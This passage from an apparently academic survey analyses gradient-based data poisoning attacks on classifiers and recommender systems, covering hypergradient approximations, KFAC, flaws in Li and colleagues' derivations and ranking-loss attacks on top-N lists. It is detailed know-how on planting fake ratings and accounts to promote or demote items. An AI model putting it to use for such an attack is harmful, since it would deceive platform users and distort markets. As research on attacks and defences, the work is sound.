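In the same paper, Grazzi and colleagues tested several bilevel methods on a poisoning problem. To lower the accuracy of a linear classifier, the attacker could add noise of limited size to 9,000 of 45,000 images of handwritten digits. The researchers allowed each method 2 million gradients and Hessian-vector products on single examples, and tried 200 random settings for each. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images.

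Three of the methods lowered test accuracy to 77–78 per cent, taking between 155 and 418 training steps per change to the data in their best settings. Two of them used warm starts and the third, introduced in the same paper, did not, so warm starts made little difference. Two single-loop methods left accuracy at about 91 per cent, compared with the 92.3 per cent that logistic regression trained on clean digits reached in Liao and colleagues' later experiments, though with different settings. A third single-loop method lowered accuracy to 83 per cent. It used all the training images at every step, whereas the other two used random samples of 90. Those two therefore seem to be weaker partly because of noise in the samples, and not only because of the single step.

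### Methods without second derivatives

Another group of methods avoids the Hessian altogether. Let V(p) be the lowest training loss that any parameters can achieve on the data with p included. Requiring that θ solve the inner problem is the same as requiring that L(p, θ) be no greater than V(p). The attacker can turn this requirement into a penalty and minimise

−A(θ) + σ [ L(p, θ) − V(p) ]

over both p and θ, where the constant σ sets the weight of the penalty.

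For a given p, this involves training two models. One minimises the training loss, and the other minimises the penalised objective, which shifts its estimate slightly towards the attacker's goal. In the one-number example, the first estimate is p/10 and the second is p/10 + 1/(20σ). The derivative of the penalised objective with respect to p is σ times the difference between ∂L/∂p at the two estimates, which is −0.1 for any positive σ. Since the attacker is now minimising −A, this gives the same hypergradient of 0.1 as before, using only first derivatives. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic and the objective is linear. In general it is approximate and improves as σ grows.

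This approach requires training a second set of parameters and tuning a penalty. Liao and colleagues consider its scalability less clear than that of implicit differentiation. In their poisoning experiments, one such method, BOME, was about as fast as their own but produced weaker attacks.

### Better curvature estimates

Liao and colleagues' method keeps the implicit formula but replaces the Hessian with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), an approximation that is easy to invert. KFAC ignores interactions between the layers of a neural network. For each layer it stores two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, approximates that layer's block of the Hessian, and inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the product.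 A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact Hessian block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million in total.

They first tested the approximation on linear regression with 100 data points, where they could compute the exact inverse. The relative error of KFAC stayed at 0.8 per cent as the number of parameters rose from 10 to 500. Ten iterations of conjugate gradients had an error of less than 0.1 per cent with 10 or 100 parameters, but 7.8 per cent with 500. The identity matrix had an error of 49 per cent with 500 parameters. The test favours KFAC because KFAC's structure matches the Hessian exactly for linear regression with squared error.

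Poisoning is a harder test. Liao and colleagues took Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, in which a neural network generates the planted examples, and changed only how it handles the inverse Hessian. The planted data amounted to 3 per cent, and they measured the damage on a newly trained model. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over five runs, in percentage points, and the time the attack took.

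| Model and images | Clean accuracy (%) | Original attack | With KFAC | BOME | Changed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | 92.34 | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST digits | 98.02 | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.30 | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

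KFAC made the attack stronger on all three models and cut the time by 40 to 70 per cent. Part of the apparent robustness in the earlier results therefore came from a poor solver. KFAC may have helped because the Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvature, in which case conjugate gradients is not guaranteed to converge, whereas KFAC approximates a related matrix that has no negative curvature. This cannot explain the gain on logistic regression, whose loss is convex. The more likely causes there are too few solver iterations or noise from small batches of data.

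A more accurate hypergradient does not always produce the best attack. Liao and colleagues also tried to make a whole set of photographs useless for training by adding a small perturbation to every image. A standard network trained on the clean photographs classified 92.4 per cent of test images correctly. The KFAC method reduced this to 42.3 per cent in 3.8 hours, while conjugate gradients reduced it to 78.2 per cent in 11.5 hours. A simpler method that does not involve a bilevel problem reduced it to 32.7 per cent in under half an hour.

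### Kinks in the training loss

Many models have a training loss with sharp corners, where the second derivatives in the implicit formula do not exist. If the one-number example uses the penalty 2|θ|, the kind LASSO uses, instead of λθ², the trained estimate is 0 for any planted rating p between −1 and 1, and (p − 1)/10 for any p above 1. An attacker who starts at p = 0 finds a hypergradient of zero and stops, although p = 2 would raise the estimate to 0.1.

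Biggio and colleagues faced this problem in their 2012 attack on support vector machines. They derived their gradient from the machine's optimality conditions, which group the training examples into those on the margin, those that violate it, and those safely outside it. The formula is valid only while no example changes group, so they moved the planted point in small fixed steps. If the point moved safely outside the margin, it no longer affected the boundary and the search stalled, just as it does at p = 0.

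As one remedy, *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* replaces each corner with a short curve and adds a small squared penalty to guarantee a single solution. Both changes shrink towards zero as the search proceeds. If a parabola replaces the tip of 2|θ| for estimates within 0.2 of zero, the trained estimate becomes p/15 over the whole permitted range. The hypergradient at p = 0 is now 1/15, and the attacker raises p to 2. The method also computes hypergradients at several random points near the current one, because the gradient on one side of a kink can be misleading about the other side.

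The paper tests this on an attack against the elastic net. The attacker could shift the responses of 100 training points by about 3 per cent of their overall magnitude. Averaged over five artificial data sets, the attack raised the validation error from 8.5 to 17.0, and the search took 2.9 seconds on a laptop. A random search over 2,000 permitted shifts took 26.2 seconds and raised the error to only 11.3. The theory requires 101 nearby points at each step, but five worked just as well in about a twelfth of the time. On new data, the poisoned model's error was 13.3. The validation figure overstates the damage because the attacker had optimised against that set.

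### Several solutions and flat directions

When the training loss has several minima, the implicit formula gives a separate response for each. In the earlier example, where the model predicts θ² for one film and θ for another, training on a rating of p for the first film can end at √p or −√p. For p = 1, the formula gives a response of 0.5 at the first solution and −0.5 at the second. Both are correct locally, but they imply opposite changes to the rating. Unrolling selects one of these responses only for a given starting point, and an attacker rarely knows where the owner's training will start.

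The outer problem can also have several solutions. An attacker who wants to increase the squared error on the nine genuine ratings has the objective 9θ*² = 0.09p². Its slope is zero at p = 0, the attacker's worst choice, so a search that starts there never moves. In larger problems, following the hypergradient generally leads to a local maximum, and the result depends on where the search starts.

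Another difficulty is that the Hessian has no inverse if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the training loss, because the curvature in that direction is zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature before inverting. With a constant of 0.001, a curvature of 20 barely changes, while a curvature of zero becomes 0.001 and the inverse exists. However, damping understates the response in nearly flat directions, which introduces some bias when those directions matter to the attacker.

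In matrix factorisation, the rotations that leave every prediction the same are flat directions. They are harmless when the outer objective depends only on predicted ratings, because the objective then has no gradient along them and the damped system gives them no weight in the hypergradient.

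## Attacking a matrix factorisation model

In 2016, Li and colleagues extended implicit differentiation from attacks on classifiers and regression to attacks on recommenders. Their attacker has the complete knowledge and the budget described earlier, with at most B ratings per fake user and every rating between −Λ and Λ. The inner problem is ordinary matrix factorisation on the enlarged table. Li and colleagues write uᵢ for a genuine user's vector, ũᵢ for a fake user's vector and vⱼ for an item's vector. Training minimises

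Σ (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + Σ (M̃ᵢⱼ − ũᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ(‖U‖² + ‖Ũ‖² + ‖V‖²),

where the first sum runs over the genuine ratings M and the second over the planted ratings M̃. The matrices U, Ũ and V collect the vectors of the genuine users, the fake users and the items. (Li and colleagues allow different penalties for users and items. They also put a factor of 2 in front of each penalty and drop it in the next step, which only rescales λ.)

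### Three outer objectives

The outer objectives, which Li and colleagues call utilities, depend only on the predictions for genuine users. For an availability attack, the utility is

R_av = Σ (M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ)²,

where M̄ is the prediction of a model trained on clean data, M̂ is the prediction after the attack, and the sum covers the cells that genuine users have left empty. This measures how far the predictions move, not how wrong they become. If the planted data happened to correct a bad prediction, the attacker would still score for it.

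For an integrity attack, the attacker picks a set of target items J₀, gives each a weight wⱼ, and maximises

R_in = Σᵢ Σⱼ∈J₀ wⱼ M̂ᵢⱼ.

A positive weight promotes an item and a negative weight demotes it. The hybrid utility, μ₁R_av + μ₂R_in, combines the two aims. A negative μ₁ penalises every change in the predictions, so that the attack leaves what Li and colleagues call a "light trace".

A negative weight on R_av can change which attack is best. Suppose that μ₁ = −1, μ₂ = 1 and w = 1, and that 1,000 genuine users have not rated the target film. A strong attack raises each of their predictions for it by 0.5 and adds 350 to R_av through changes to other films. A gentler attack raises the predictions by 0.4 and adds only 40 to R_av through other films. On the integrity utility alone, the strong attack is better, with 500 against 400. But R_av also includes the target film, which adds 1,000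 × 0.5² = 250 for the strong attack and 1,000 × 0.4² = 160 for the gentler one. The total gains are 500 − 250 − 350 = −100 and 400 − 160 − 40 = 200, so the attacker prefers the gentler attack.

Li and colleagues set w = 2 in their experiments. Because the utility counts the target's own cells, moving one of the target's predictions by x in the desired direction then contributes 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. An attacker with this utility therefore has no reason to move any of the target's predictions by more than one star, even if no other prediction changes.

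### Projected gradient ascent

The attack starts from random profiles and improves the ratings by following the hypergradient, clipping any rating beyond ±Λ to that limit. The choice of items cannot be improved this way, because a set of B items cannot change by a small amount, so Li and colleagues draw B items at random for each fake user and keep them throughout. A NIPS 2016 reviewer of their paper suspected that this could severely weaken the attack, since a real attacker would probably choose the items deliberately. The reviewer also pointed out that the paper does not analyse whether the procedure converges.

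### The derivatives of the vectors

At a minimum of the training loss, the slope with respect to every vector is zero. For item j, this gives

λvⱼ = Σ (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ) uᵢ + Σ (M̃ᵢⱼ − ũᵢ·vⱼ) ũᵢ,

where the sums run over the genuine and fake users who rated the item. Collecting the terms that contain vⱼ gives

vⱼ = (λI + Sⱼ)⁻¹ (Σ Mᵢⱼuᵢ + Σ M̃ᵢⱼũᵢ).

Here Sⱼ is the sum of uuᵀ over everyone who rated item j, fake users included. This is the least-squares solution that alternating minimisation computes in the half-step for items. If all the user vectors stay fixed, its derivative with respect to the rating that fake user f gives item j is

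∂vⱼ/∂M̃_fj = (λI + Sⱼ)⁻¹ ũ_f.

The matching formula for the fake user's own vector, with all the item vectors fixed, is

∂ũ_f/∂M̃_fj = (λI + T_f)⁻¹ vⱼ,

where T_f is the sum of vvᵀ over the items that fake user f rated. For genuine users, Li and colleagues set the derivative to zero.

The item formula in the paper has uᵢ, a genuine user's vector, where it should have ũ_f, the fake user's vector. The optimality condition multiplies the planted rating by the fake user's vector, so the printed formula is missing a tilde. The version that Li and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same error.

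For an integrity attack, the item formula leads to the hypergradient

∂R_in/∂M̃_fj = wⱼ Σᵢ uᵢᵀ (λI + Sⱼ)⁻¹ ũ_f

for a target item j. The matrix Sⱼ grows with the number of ratings, so a popular item is harder to move. Take vectors of a single number, λ = 1, and a value of 1 for every user. If a film has nine raters, one of them fake, an extra star from the fake user moves the film's value by 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If it has 999 raters, the same star moves it by 0.001.

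The hypergradient also depends on the fake user's apparent taste. If a fake user's other ratings give it a taste value of −1 while genuine users have a value of 1, the derivative changes sign. That fake user should then give a film a low rating to promote it, because dislike from a user with opposite tastes raises the film's predicted rating for genuine users. A rule that always gives the target the top rating would therefore choose the wrong rating in this case.

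### What the derivatives leave out

The formulas hold one side of the model still while the other side moves, but retraining moves both. The smallest case that shows the difference has one fake user, one film, and vectors of one number each. Training minimises

(m − uv)² + λ(u² + v²),

with a planted rating of m = 5 and λ = 1. The optimality conditions are λu = (m − uv)v and λv = (m − uv)u. For a rating above λ, they give u = v = √(m − λ) = 2, and the model predicts 4 stars.

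With u fixed at 2, Li and colleagues' formula gives a derivative for v of u/(λ + u²) = 2/5 = 0.4. The true derivative, that of √(m − λ), is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. The formula overstates the film's response by 60 per cent.

The discrepancy comes from the Hessian. At this minimum, the second derivatives with respect to u alone and v alone are both 10, and the second derivative with respect to u and v together is 6. The mixed derivative with respect to either number and the rating is −4. The full implicit formula therefore solves

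10a + 6b = 4 and 6a + 10b = 4,

where a and b are the responses of u and v, and both come out at 0.25. Dropping the 6s leaves 4/10 = 0.4. In effect, Li and colleagues' formulas keep the diagonal blocks of the Hessian and discard the blocks that connect users with items.

Alternating minimisation gradually makes the adjustment that the fixed-partner derivative leaves out. The first half-step holds u fixed and moves v at a rate of 0.4, which is the fixed-partner derivative. Each unit increase in v lowers the best u by 0.6, so in the next half-step u moves at a rate of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. The rate for v then falls to 0.304, then to 0.269 one round later, and converges to 0.25.

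Setting the genuine users' derivatives to zero can matter more. Suppose a genuine user rates the film 3, the fake user rates it 4, and λ is still 1. Training gives the film a value of 2, the genuine user 1.2 and the fake user 1.6, so the genuine user's predicted rating is 2.4. According to the formula, the film's value rises by 1.6/5 = 0.32 for each extra star from the fake user, and the genuine user's prediction rises by 1.2 × 0.32 = 0.384. The true rise in the prediction is 0.096, a quarter of that. As the film's value goes up, retraining lowers the genuine user's own value to keep fitting the rating of 3.

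This example exaggerates the usual error because the genuine user has rated nothing else. Real users rate many films, which keeps their vectors from moving much, and the attacker mostly cares about people who have not yet rated the target. For them, only the movement of the film's vector affects the predicted rating. Its derivative here is overstated as 0.32 when the true value is 0.2, the same 60 per cent overstatement as before.

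Li and colleagues' formulas also ignore the effect of one film's rating on another film's value. Suppose a single fake user gives one film a 3 and another a 4, and the model fits a value of 2 for the user and values of 1.2 and 1.6 for the films. Raising the second film's rating changes the user's value, which lowers the first film's value at a rate of 0.072. The true derivative of the first film's value with respect to its own rating is 0.346, so the second film's rating has an effect about a fifth as large.

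For an availability attack, this omission is tolerable, because every rated item contributes to the utility through its own vector. For a pure integrity attack, the hypergradient is zero for every rating except those of the target items. Taken literally, the method would push the target's rating towards one end of the scale and leave the rest of the profile at its random starting values, much like Lam and Riedl's random attack. A fake user who did not rate the target would never change. If each fake user rated 25 films drawn at random from 27,000, fewer than one in a thousand would rate a given target, so the experiments presumably used profiles that deliberately included the target, or a fuller gradient.

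### Rotations and the missing inverse

Restoring the discarded blocks of the Hessian creates a new difficulty when vectors have two or more numbers. In the one-number model, u = v = −2 fits the rating as well as u = v = 2, but these are separate points, each with ordinary curvature around it. With longer vectors, the equally good solutions form a continuous set, as *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2016) points out.

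The reason is the rotations mentioned earlier, which leave every inner product unchanged. A user with the vector (1.5, 0.5) and a film with (2.0, 1.0) have a predicted rating of 3.5. After a quarter turn of both, the vectors are (−0.5, 1.5) and (−1.0, 2.0), and the prediction is still 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5. The squared error stays the same, and so does the penalty, because rotation does not change a vector's length.

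Replacing U with UR and V with VR, for any rotation R, leaves the product unchanged, since (UR)(VR)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, note that the usual penalty, which applies to U and V separately, determines the solution up to such rotations. If the penalty applied only to the product, the model could also stretch one column of U and shrink the matching column of V.

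Rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves the training loss unchanged, whatever the value of λ. A model with k factors has k(k − 1)/2 independent directions of rotation, which is 1 for k = 2, 190 for k = 20 and 4,950 for k = 100. The full Hessian of a matrix factorisation model with two or more factors therefore generally has no inverse, and the implicit formula, which needs that inverse, fails as written.

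Damping, described earlier, is one remedy, and *RelatIF* (2020) uses it in its method for tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Another is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and assigns no movement to the flat directions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes the same idea as holding fixed the parameters that cause the problem. In the one-number example, the Hessian's curvatures are 16 and 4, both non-zero, so the pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse.

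The choice of remedy has little effect on the attack. *A Generalized Alternating Method for Bilevel Learning under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2023) shows that, for a class of losses with flat sets of minima, the linear system has infinitely many solutions but they all give the same hypergradient. In matrix factorisation, a very small turn moves the user above in proportion to (−0.5, 1.5) and the film in proportion to (−1.0, 2.0). The user's movement changes the prediction by −0.5 × 2.0 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the film's changes it by 1.5 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.5. These changes cancel, so adding any amount of turning to the solution leaves the predictions, and an objective based on them, unchanged.

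*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a pseudo-inverse formula for a wider class of problems in which the minima form a smooth surface. The theorem requires the outer objective to have a single best point on that surface. When several points tie, the optimistic value can have kinks, because a small change in the data can switch the choice from one point to another. With rotations, every point ties, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the tie is harmless because all the points give the same predictions.

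A matrix factorisation model can also have minima that are not rotations of one another. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, explain that missing entries can distort the curvature of the loss and create spurious local minima, even in linear models. They prove that gradient descent avoids this problem if it starts from a sufficiently good estimate and if, among other conditions, each cell is equally likely to be observed. Real ratings violate the last condition, because people choose which films to watch and rate. Even with an exact formula, therefore, an attacker who does not know the owner's starting point cannot be sure of differentiating at the right minimum.

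Li and colleagues' formulas avoid the problem of the missing inverse. The matrices λI + Sⱼ and λI + T_f always have inverses when λ is positive, because item vectors cannot rotate to an equally good position while the user vectors stay fixed. The matrices are also small, with only k rows and columns. The fixed-partner approximation provides these advantages but causes the errors described above.

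### The nuclear norm

Li and colleagues also attacked nuclear norm minimisation. The training loss is the squared error on the genuine and planted ratings plus 2λ times the nuclear norm of the whole table, including the fake users' rows. This norm is difficult to handle because it isn't differentiable where a singular value is zero, and many singular values are zero after training.

With a single cell, the nuclear norm of x is |x|, so training minimises (m − x)² + 2λ|x|. For m = 5 and λ = 1, the minimum is at x = 4, the same prediction as in the two-vector example. The predictions match because the smallest value of u² + v² when uv = x is 2|x|, which makes the two penalties equal. With λ = 1, any rating between −1 and 1 gives x = 0, as with the LASSO-type penalty discussed earlier.

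At a kink, a function has no single slope. It has a set of subgradients, the slopes of all the lines that touch the function at that point without crossing above it. For |x| at zero, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1. For a table with the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V now have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the non-zero singular values, the subgradients of the nuclear norm are

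UVᵀ + W,

where W is any matrix with UᵀW = 0, WV = 0 and no singular value above 1. The UVᵀ part is the definite slope along the directions that the model uses. W covers the directions in which the singular values are zero, and it plays the part of the free number between −1 and 1.

At the minimum, the error on each rated cell must equal λ times the corresponding entry of a subgradient. For a planted rating, this gives

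M̃ᵢⱼ = ũᵢᵀ(Σ + λI)vⱼ + λw̃ᵢⱼ,

where ũᵢ and vⱼ are now rows of the decomposition. Li and colleagues treat the equations for one fake user as a linear system for ũᵢ and hold everything else fixed, including W. The system may have no exact solution, or many, depending on how the number of ratings compares with the rank. They therefore add a small penalty on the length of ũᵢ, which guarantees one answer. They treat the item vectors in the same way.

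The formula for the singular values is less sound. Li and colleagues take the equation for a single rating, hold everything in it fixed except the singular value σₖ, and obtain a derivative of 1/(ũᵢₖvⱼₖ). But the same singular value appears in the equations for all the ratings. In a table with one fake user, who rates two films 3 and 4, the trained singular value is √(3² + 4²) − 1 = 4, with ũ = 1 and v = (0.6, 0.8). Raising the first rating by 0.1 increases the singular value by about 0.06, so the true derivative is the product ũv = 0.6. The formula gives the reciprocal, 1.67. In this fully rated table, it would give the largest derivative to the film with the least influence on the singular value.

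### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues tested the attack on alternating minimisation with a MovieLens data set of 20 million ratings from 138,000 users on 27,000 films. They shifted the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2. Nuclear norm minimisation takes more computation, so they tested the attack on that method with a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films. They compared their attacks with a uniform attack, which gives the fake users random ratings for randomly selected films.

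They measured the root-mean-square difference between the predictions before and after the attack, and the average predicted rating of one target film, chosen at random from those with an average near 0.8. They call the first measure RMSE, although it compares the poisoned model's predictions with the clean model's rather than with real ratings.

Most of the results appear only as curves plotted against the percentage of fake profiles. The curves show that projected gradient ascent moved the predictions furthest and the uniform attack least. A variant that makes fake users resemble genuine ones moved them slightly less than projected gradient ascent did. An attacker who also wanted to lower the target's rating moved the predictions a little less than one who pursued availability alone. In the integrity attacks, both optimised methods shifted the target's rating more than the uniform attack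 did. The smaller nuclear norm tests showed a similar pattern.

For alternating minimisation, Li and colleagues report that an attacker who cared only about demoting the target film lowered its average from 0.8 to about −0.3. With the light-trace penalty, the average fell only to about −0.1. They attribute the difference to the attacker's effort to avoid disturbing the rest of the system. The penalty on the target's own cells is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. With w = 2, that penalty removes any reason to lower the film by more than one star, to −0.2, and the observed fall was 0.9.

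The optimised availability attacks did only modestly better than random ratings. Another conference reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper saw little difference from the uniform attack in the curves until fake profiles reached 10 or even 15 per cent. On a site with 138,000 users, 10 per cent is 13,800 accounts. The reviewer also called the uniform attack too weak a comparison for integrity attacks, because anyone trying to promote a film would at least rate that film. The experiments do not include the average or bandwagon attacks, so they do not show how much optimisation improves on sensible hand-written rules.

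### How much of the gradient earlier attacks used

In 2020, Tang and colleagues argued that the gradients used in Li and colleagues' attack, and in three later ones, made those attacks weaker than they could have been. They split the hypergradient into a direct term, ∂A/∂p, and a term for the effect through the trained parameters, and wrote that all four earlier studies had "completely ignored" the second term.

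That is consistent with Li and colleagues' derivation, which does differentiate trained vectors but accounts only for the half-step of retraining that updates the items. Tang and colleagues substitute the formula for the item vectors at the end of alternating minimisation into the predictions, which then contain the planted ratings explicitly. Differentiating the predictions with the user vectors held constant gives the direct term. This is the same derivative of vⱼ that Li and colleagues obtained from the optimality conditions. Their derivation leaves out the response of the user vectors and everything that follows from it. In the two-vector example, it gives the 0.4 but omits the correction that reduces it to 0.25.

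If the owner trains the model by gradient descent, the predictions are products of user and item vectors, so the direct term is zero and the whole hypergradient comes from the second term. Tang and colleagues computed it by unrolling the training of WRMF, the matrix factorisation model for clicks.

Their first test used artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, in which 88 per cent of the cells were empty. The attacker wanted to promote one item, and minimised a loss that falls as the item's predicted score rises relative to the scores of all the other items. The attacker changed the fake clicks 50 times, training the surrogate model for 100 steps after each change. After each change, the attacker also converted the fractional values back into clicks by setting values of 0.2 or more to 1 and the rest to 0. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, this lets the attacker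 choose which items each fake user clicks on.

When Tang and colleagues unrolled all 100 training steps, the target item appeared in the top-ten lists of about 511 of the 900 genuine users, a hit ratio (HR@10) of 0.568. The average item appears in 3.3 per cent of lists, since each list holds ten of the 300 items. The recommender's overall accuracy for genuine users hardly changed, as in Lam and Riedl's experiments.

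To save memory and time, Tang and colleagues also tried going back through only the last few steps. Using the last 5 of the 100 steps gave a hit ratio of 0.368, or 65 per cent of the full result, and required storing only a twentieth as many parameters. They warn that the ratio may differ for other data and models. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the model exactly, controlled one account in ten, and faced no stated limit on the number of clicks per fake user.

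Later results on real data are less dramatic. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Tang and colleagues' method as their representative gradient-based attack to promote five random films on MovieLens. When the victim model was WRMF, the same model as the surrogate, HR@10 was 32 per cent higher than on clean data. Other victim models were less affected.

### A surrogate model that reads the data directly

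Tang and colleagues also designed a surrogate model for which the direct term is not zero. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Each input is one item's column in the table, which records which users, genuine and fake, have clicked on that item. The network compresses this column to 32 numbers, and the reconstruction gives a predicted score for every user. A fake click is therefore part of the model's input as well as its training data.

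The direct term measures what happens when the fake click changes the input and the network's weights stay the same. It needs no unrolling and almost no extra time or memory. On the artificial data, an attack that used only this term worked, but one that also unrolled many training steps did significantly better. This supports the complaint that earlier attacks were less effective than they could have been.

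However, unrolling all 100 steps did not produce the strongest attack on the autoencoder. Tang and colleagues suggest that the outer problem has many local optima, and that a slightly inaccurate gradient can act as noise that helps the search escape a poor one. The threshold may also matter. The exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a fake click, but the attack eventually has to round every value to 0 or 1, and the best direction for a tiny step may not lead to the best set of whole clicks.

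## Attacks on ranked lists, click data and social recommenders

A seller gains from planted ratings only if the product appears in people's lists, and raising its predicted rating does not always achieve that. Suppose Anna and Ben each see a list of ten recommended films. Anna's predicted rating for the target film is 4.2, and the tenth film on her list has 4.4. Ben's figures are 2.5 and 4.8. One attack raises Anna's prediction for the target by 0.1 and Ben's by 1.5, an average of 0.8 stars, but the film stays off both lists. Another raises Anna's by 0.3 and Ben's by 0.1, an average of only 0.2, but the film enters Anna's list.

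Li and colleagues' integrity utility adds up predicted ratings, so it is higher for the first attack, while the hit ratio is higher for the second. An item's rank also depends on the predicted ratings of other items. If the planted ratings raise Anna's predicted ratings for both the target and her tenth-ranked film by 0.3, the target is no closer to entering her list.

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses the hit ratio as the outer objective. The attacker adds m fake users to a matrix factorisation model. Each fake user gives the target item the top rating and gives whole-star ratings to at most n other items, called filler items.

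### Steps and whole clicks

The hit ratio is a step function that jumps when the target enters someone's list and is flat in between, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ben's predicted rating for the target could rise by two stars without changing the hit ratio. Even an exact hypergradient would usually be zero and give the attacker no direction to follow.

The planted data are also discrete, since a click either happens or does not. Because each account is limited to a certain number of items, the attacker must leave nearly every cell empty. Xie and colleagues note that the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of planted clicks. One of Fang and colleagues' data sets covers 25,229 businesses, and a fake user who rates 20 of them can choose them in more than 10⁶⁹ ways, not counting the choice of star ratings.

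### Smooth ranking losses

The usual remedy for the flat hit ratio is to replace it with a smooth loss. For click data, Tang and colleagues minimised

−Σᵤ log [ exp(rᵤₜ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵤᵢ) ],

where rᵤₜ is user u's predicted score for the target t, and the sum over i covers all items. The fraction approaches 1 as the target pulls ahead of everything else. In a catalogue of thousands of films, the fraction is tiny for both Anna and Ben, so the loss falls by almost 1 for each star that either prediction gains. This loss takes account of competing items, but in the example it would still favour the attack that wins nobody.

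Fang and colleagues compare the target only with the items already on each user's list, Γᵤ. Their loss is

Σᵤ Σ_{i∈Γᵤ} g(rᵤᵢ − rᵤₜ), with g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b)).

The function g is close to 1 when the listed item is well ahead of the target, 0.5 when they tie, and close to 0 when the target is well ahead. The inner sum therefore roughly counts the listed items that outrank the target.

The constant b sets how gradual the step is. With b = 1, a small rise in Anna's prediction reduces the loss three times as much as the same rise in Ben's, because hers is closer to the threshold. Fang and colleagues set b to 0.01, which approximates the step more closely but makes the loss almost flat away from the threshold. The slope is 25 per star when the prediction equals the threshold, 0.005 when the gap is 0.1 stars, and practically zero at Anna's gap of 0.2. The gradient therefore depends almost entirely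 on users whose predictions have nearly reached the threshold.

The loss also depends on how many listed items the target outranks for each user, whereas the hit ratio depends only on how many users have the target on their list. Moving the target from 11th place to first for one user puts it ahead of ten listed items and reduces the loss by about ten. Moving it from 11th place to tenth for five users reduces the loss by about five but produces five hits instead of one.

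*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this problem by comparing the target only with the lowest item on the list. The loss for each user is the logarithm of that item's score minus the logarithm of the target's, and it stops falling once the target's log score is higher by a margin κ. The paper sets κ = 1, so the target's score must be about 2.7 times the lowest item's. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the target cannot reach that margin if the lowest item scores above 0.37. Some effort therefore still goes into users who already count as hits.

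Neighbourhood methods have another step, because a fake user affects someone's predictions only by becoming one of that person's K nearest neighbours. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) smooth both steps with the function g. One sum compares the fake user's similarity with that of each current neighbour, and the other compares the target with each listed item. The attacker has to choose how to weight the two sums.

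In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), the fake users also write reviews, and the outer objective combines promotion with avoiding detection. The two inner problems are training the recommender and training a detector of fake profiles.

### Rounding, and adding one account at a time

For discrete data, the attacker usually treats ratings as continuous, optimises them using gradients, and converts the result back to discrete values. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of a fake user's ratings to push many of those ratings towards zero, then keep the n items with the highest values.

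The relaxation changes the inner problem as well as the data. The relaxed training loss includes an error term for every item in the fake user's row, even those with a value of zero. An empty cell therefore acts as the lowest possible rating during the optimisation, whereas the real recommender ignores empty cells. On the data set of 25,229 businesses, the relaxed fake user rates all of them, while the final fake user rates 21.

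Fang and colleagues then discard the optimised ratings. They give the target the maximum rating and each filler item a random rating drawn around its mean among genuine users. Chen and colleagues do the same. The result is Lam and Riedl's average attack with a more careful choice of items. The random ratings make the accounts look more normal, but the attack loses any benefit from the optimised ratings themselves. It also never selects an item because a low rating of it would help, since it keeps only the items with the highest optimised values.

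Both attacks create fake users one at a time, retraining the model with each new account included. This makes each optimisation problem smaller, but the attacker never revises earlier accounts. Suppose one fake user can raise the target by 0.2 stars for one group of people. The target is just under 0.2 stars short of the list in a group of 30, and just under 0.4 short in a group of 100. With two accounts, the best plan is to aim both at the larger group, which puts the target on 100 people's lists. An attacker who adds accounts one at a time and maximises hits at each step would aim the first at the smaller group, and the second could not raise the target enough for the larger group on its own. A smooth loss reduces this problem because it gives some credit for partial progress, provided b is not too small.

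### Choosing influential users

Fang and colleagues compute the gradient using Li and colleagues' formula for how an item's vector responds to a rating, with the fake user's vector in the correct place. They also keep the formula's main approximation, that a rating affects only the vector of the item rated. Under this approximation, their loss gives a filler item a gradient only if the item is on some user's list, where it competes with the target. Only the penalty acts on the ratings of the other filler items. Unless their program used a fuller gradient than the paper describes, the choice among those items depends largely on the starting values.

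Their main innovation is to optimise the loss over 400 "influential" users instead of everybody. They use influence functions to estimate how much deleting one of user k's ratings would change each person's predicted rating of the target. They take the absolute values and add them up over all people and all of k's ratings, which gives user k's influence, π(k, t). The influence of a set S is

F(S, t) = Σ_{k∈S} π(k, t),

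and they look for the 400 users with the largest F.

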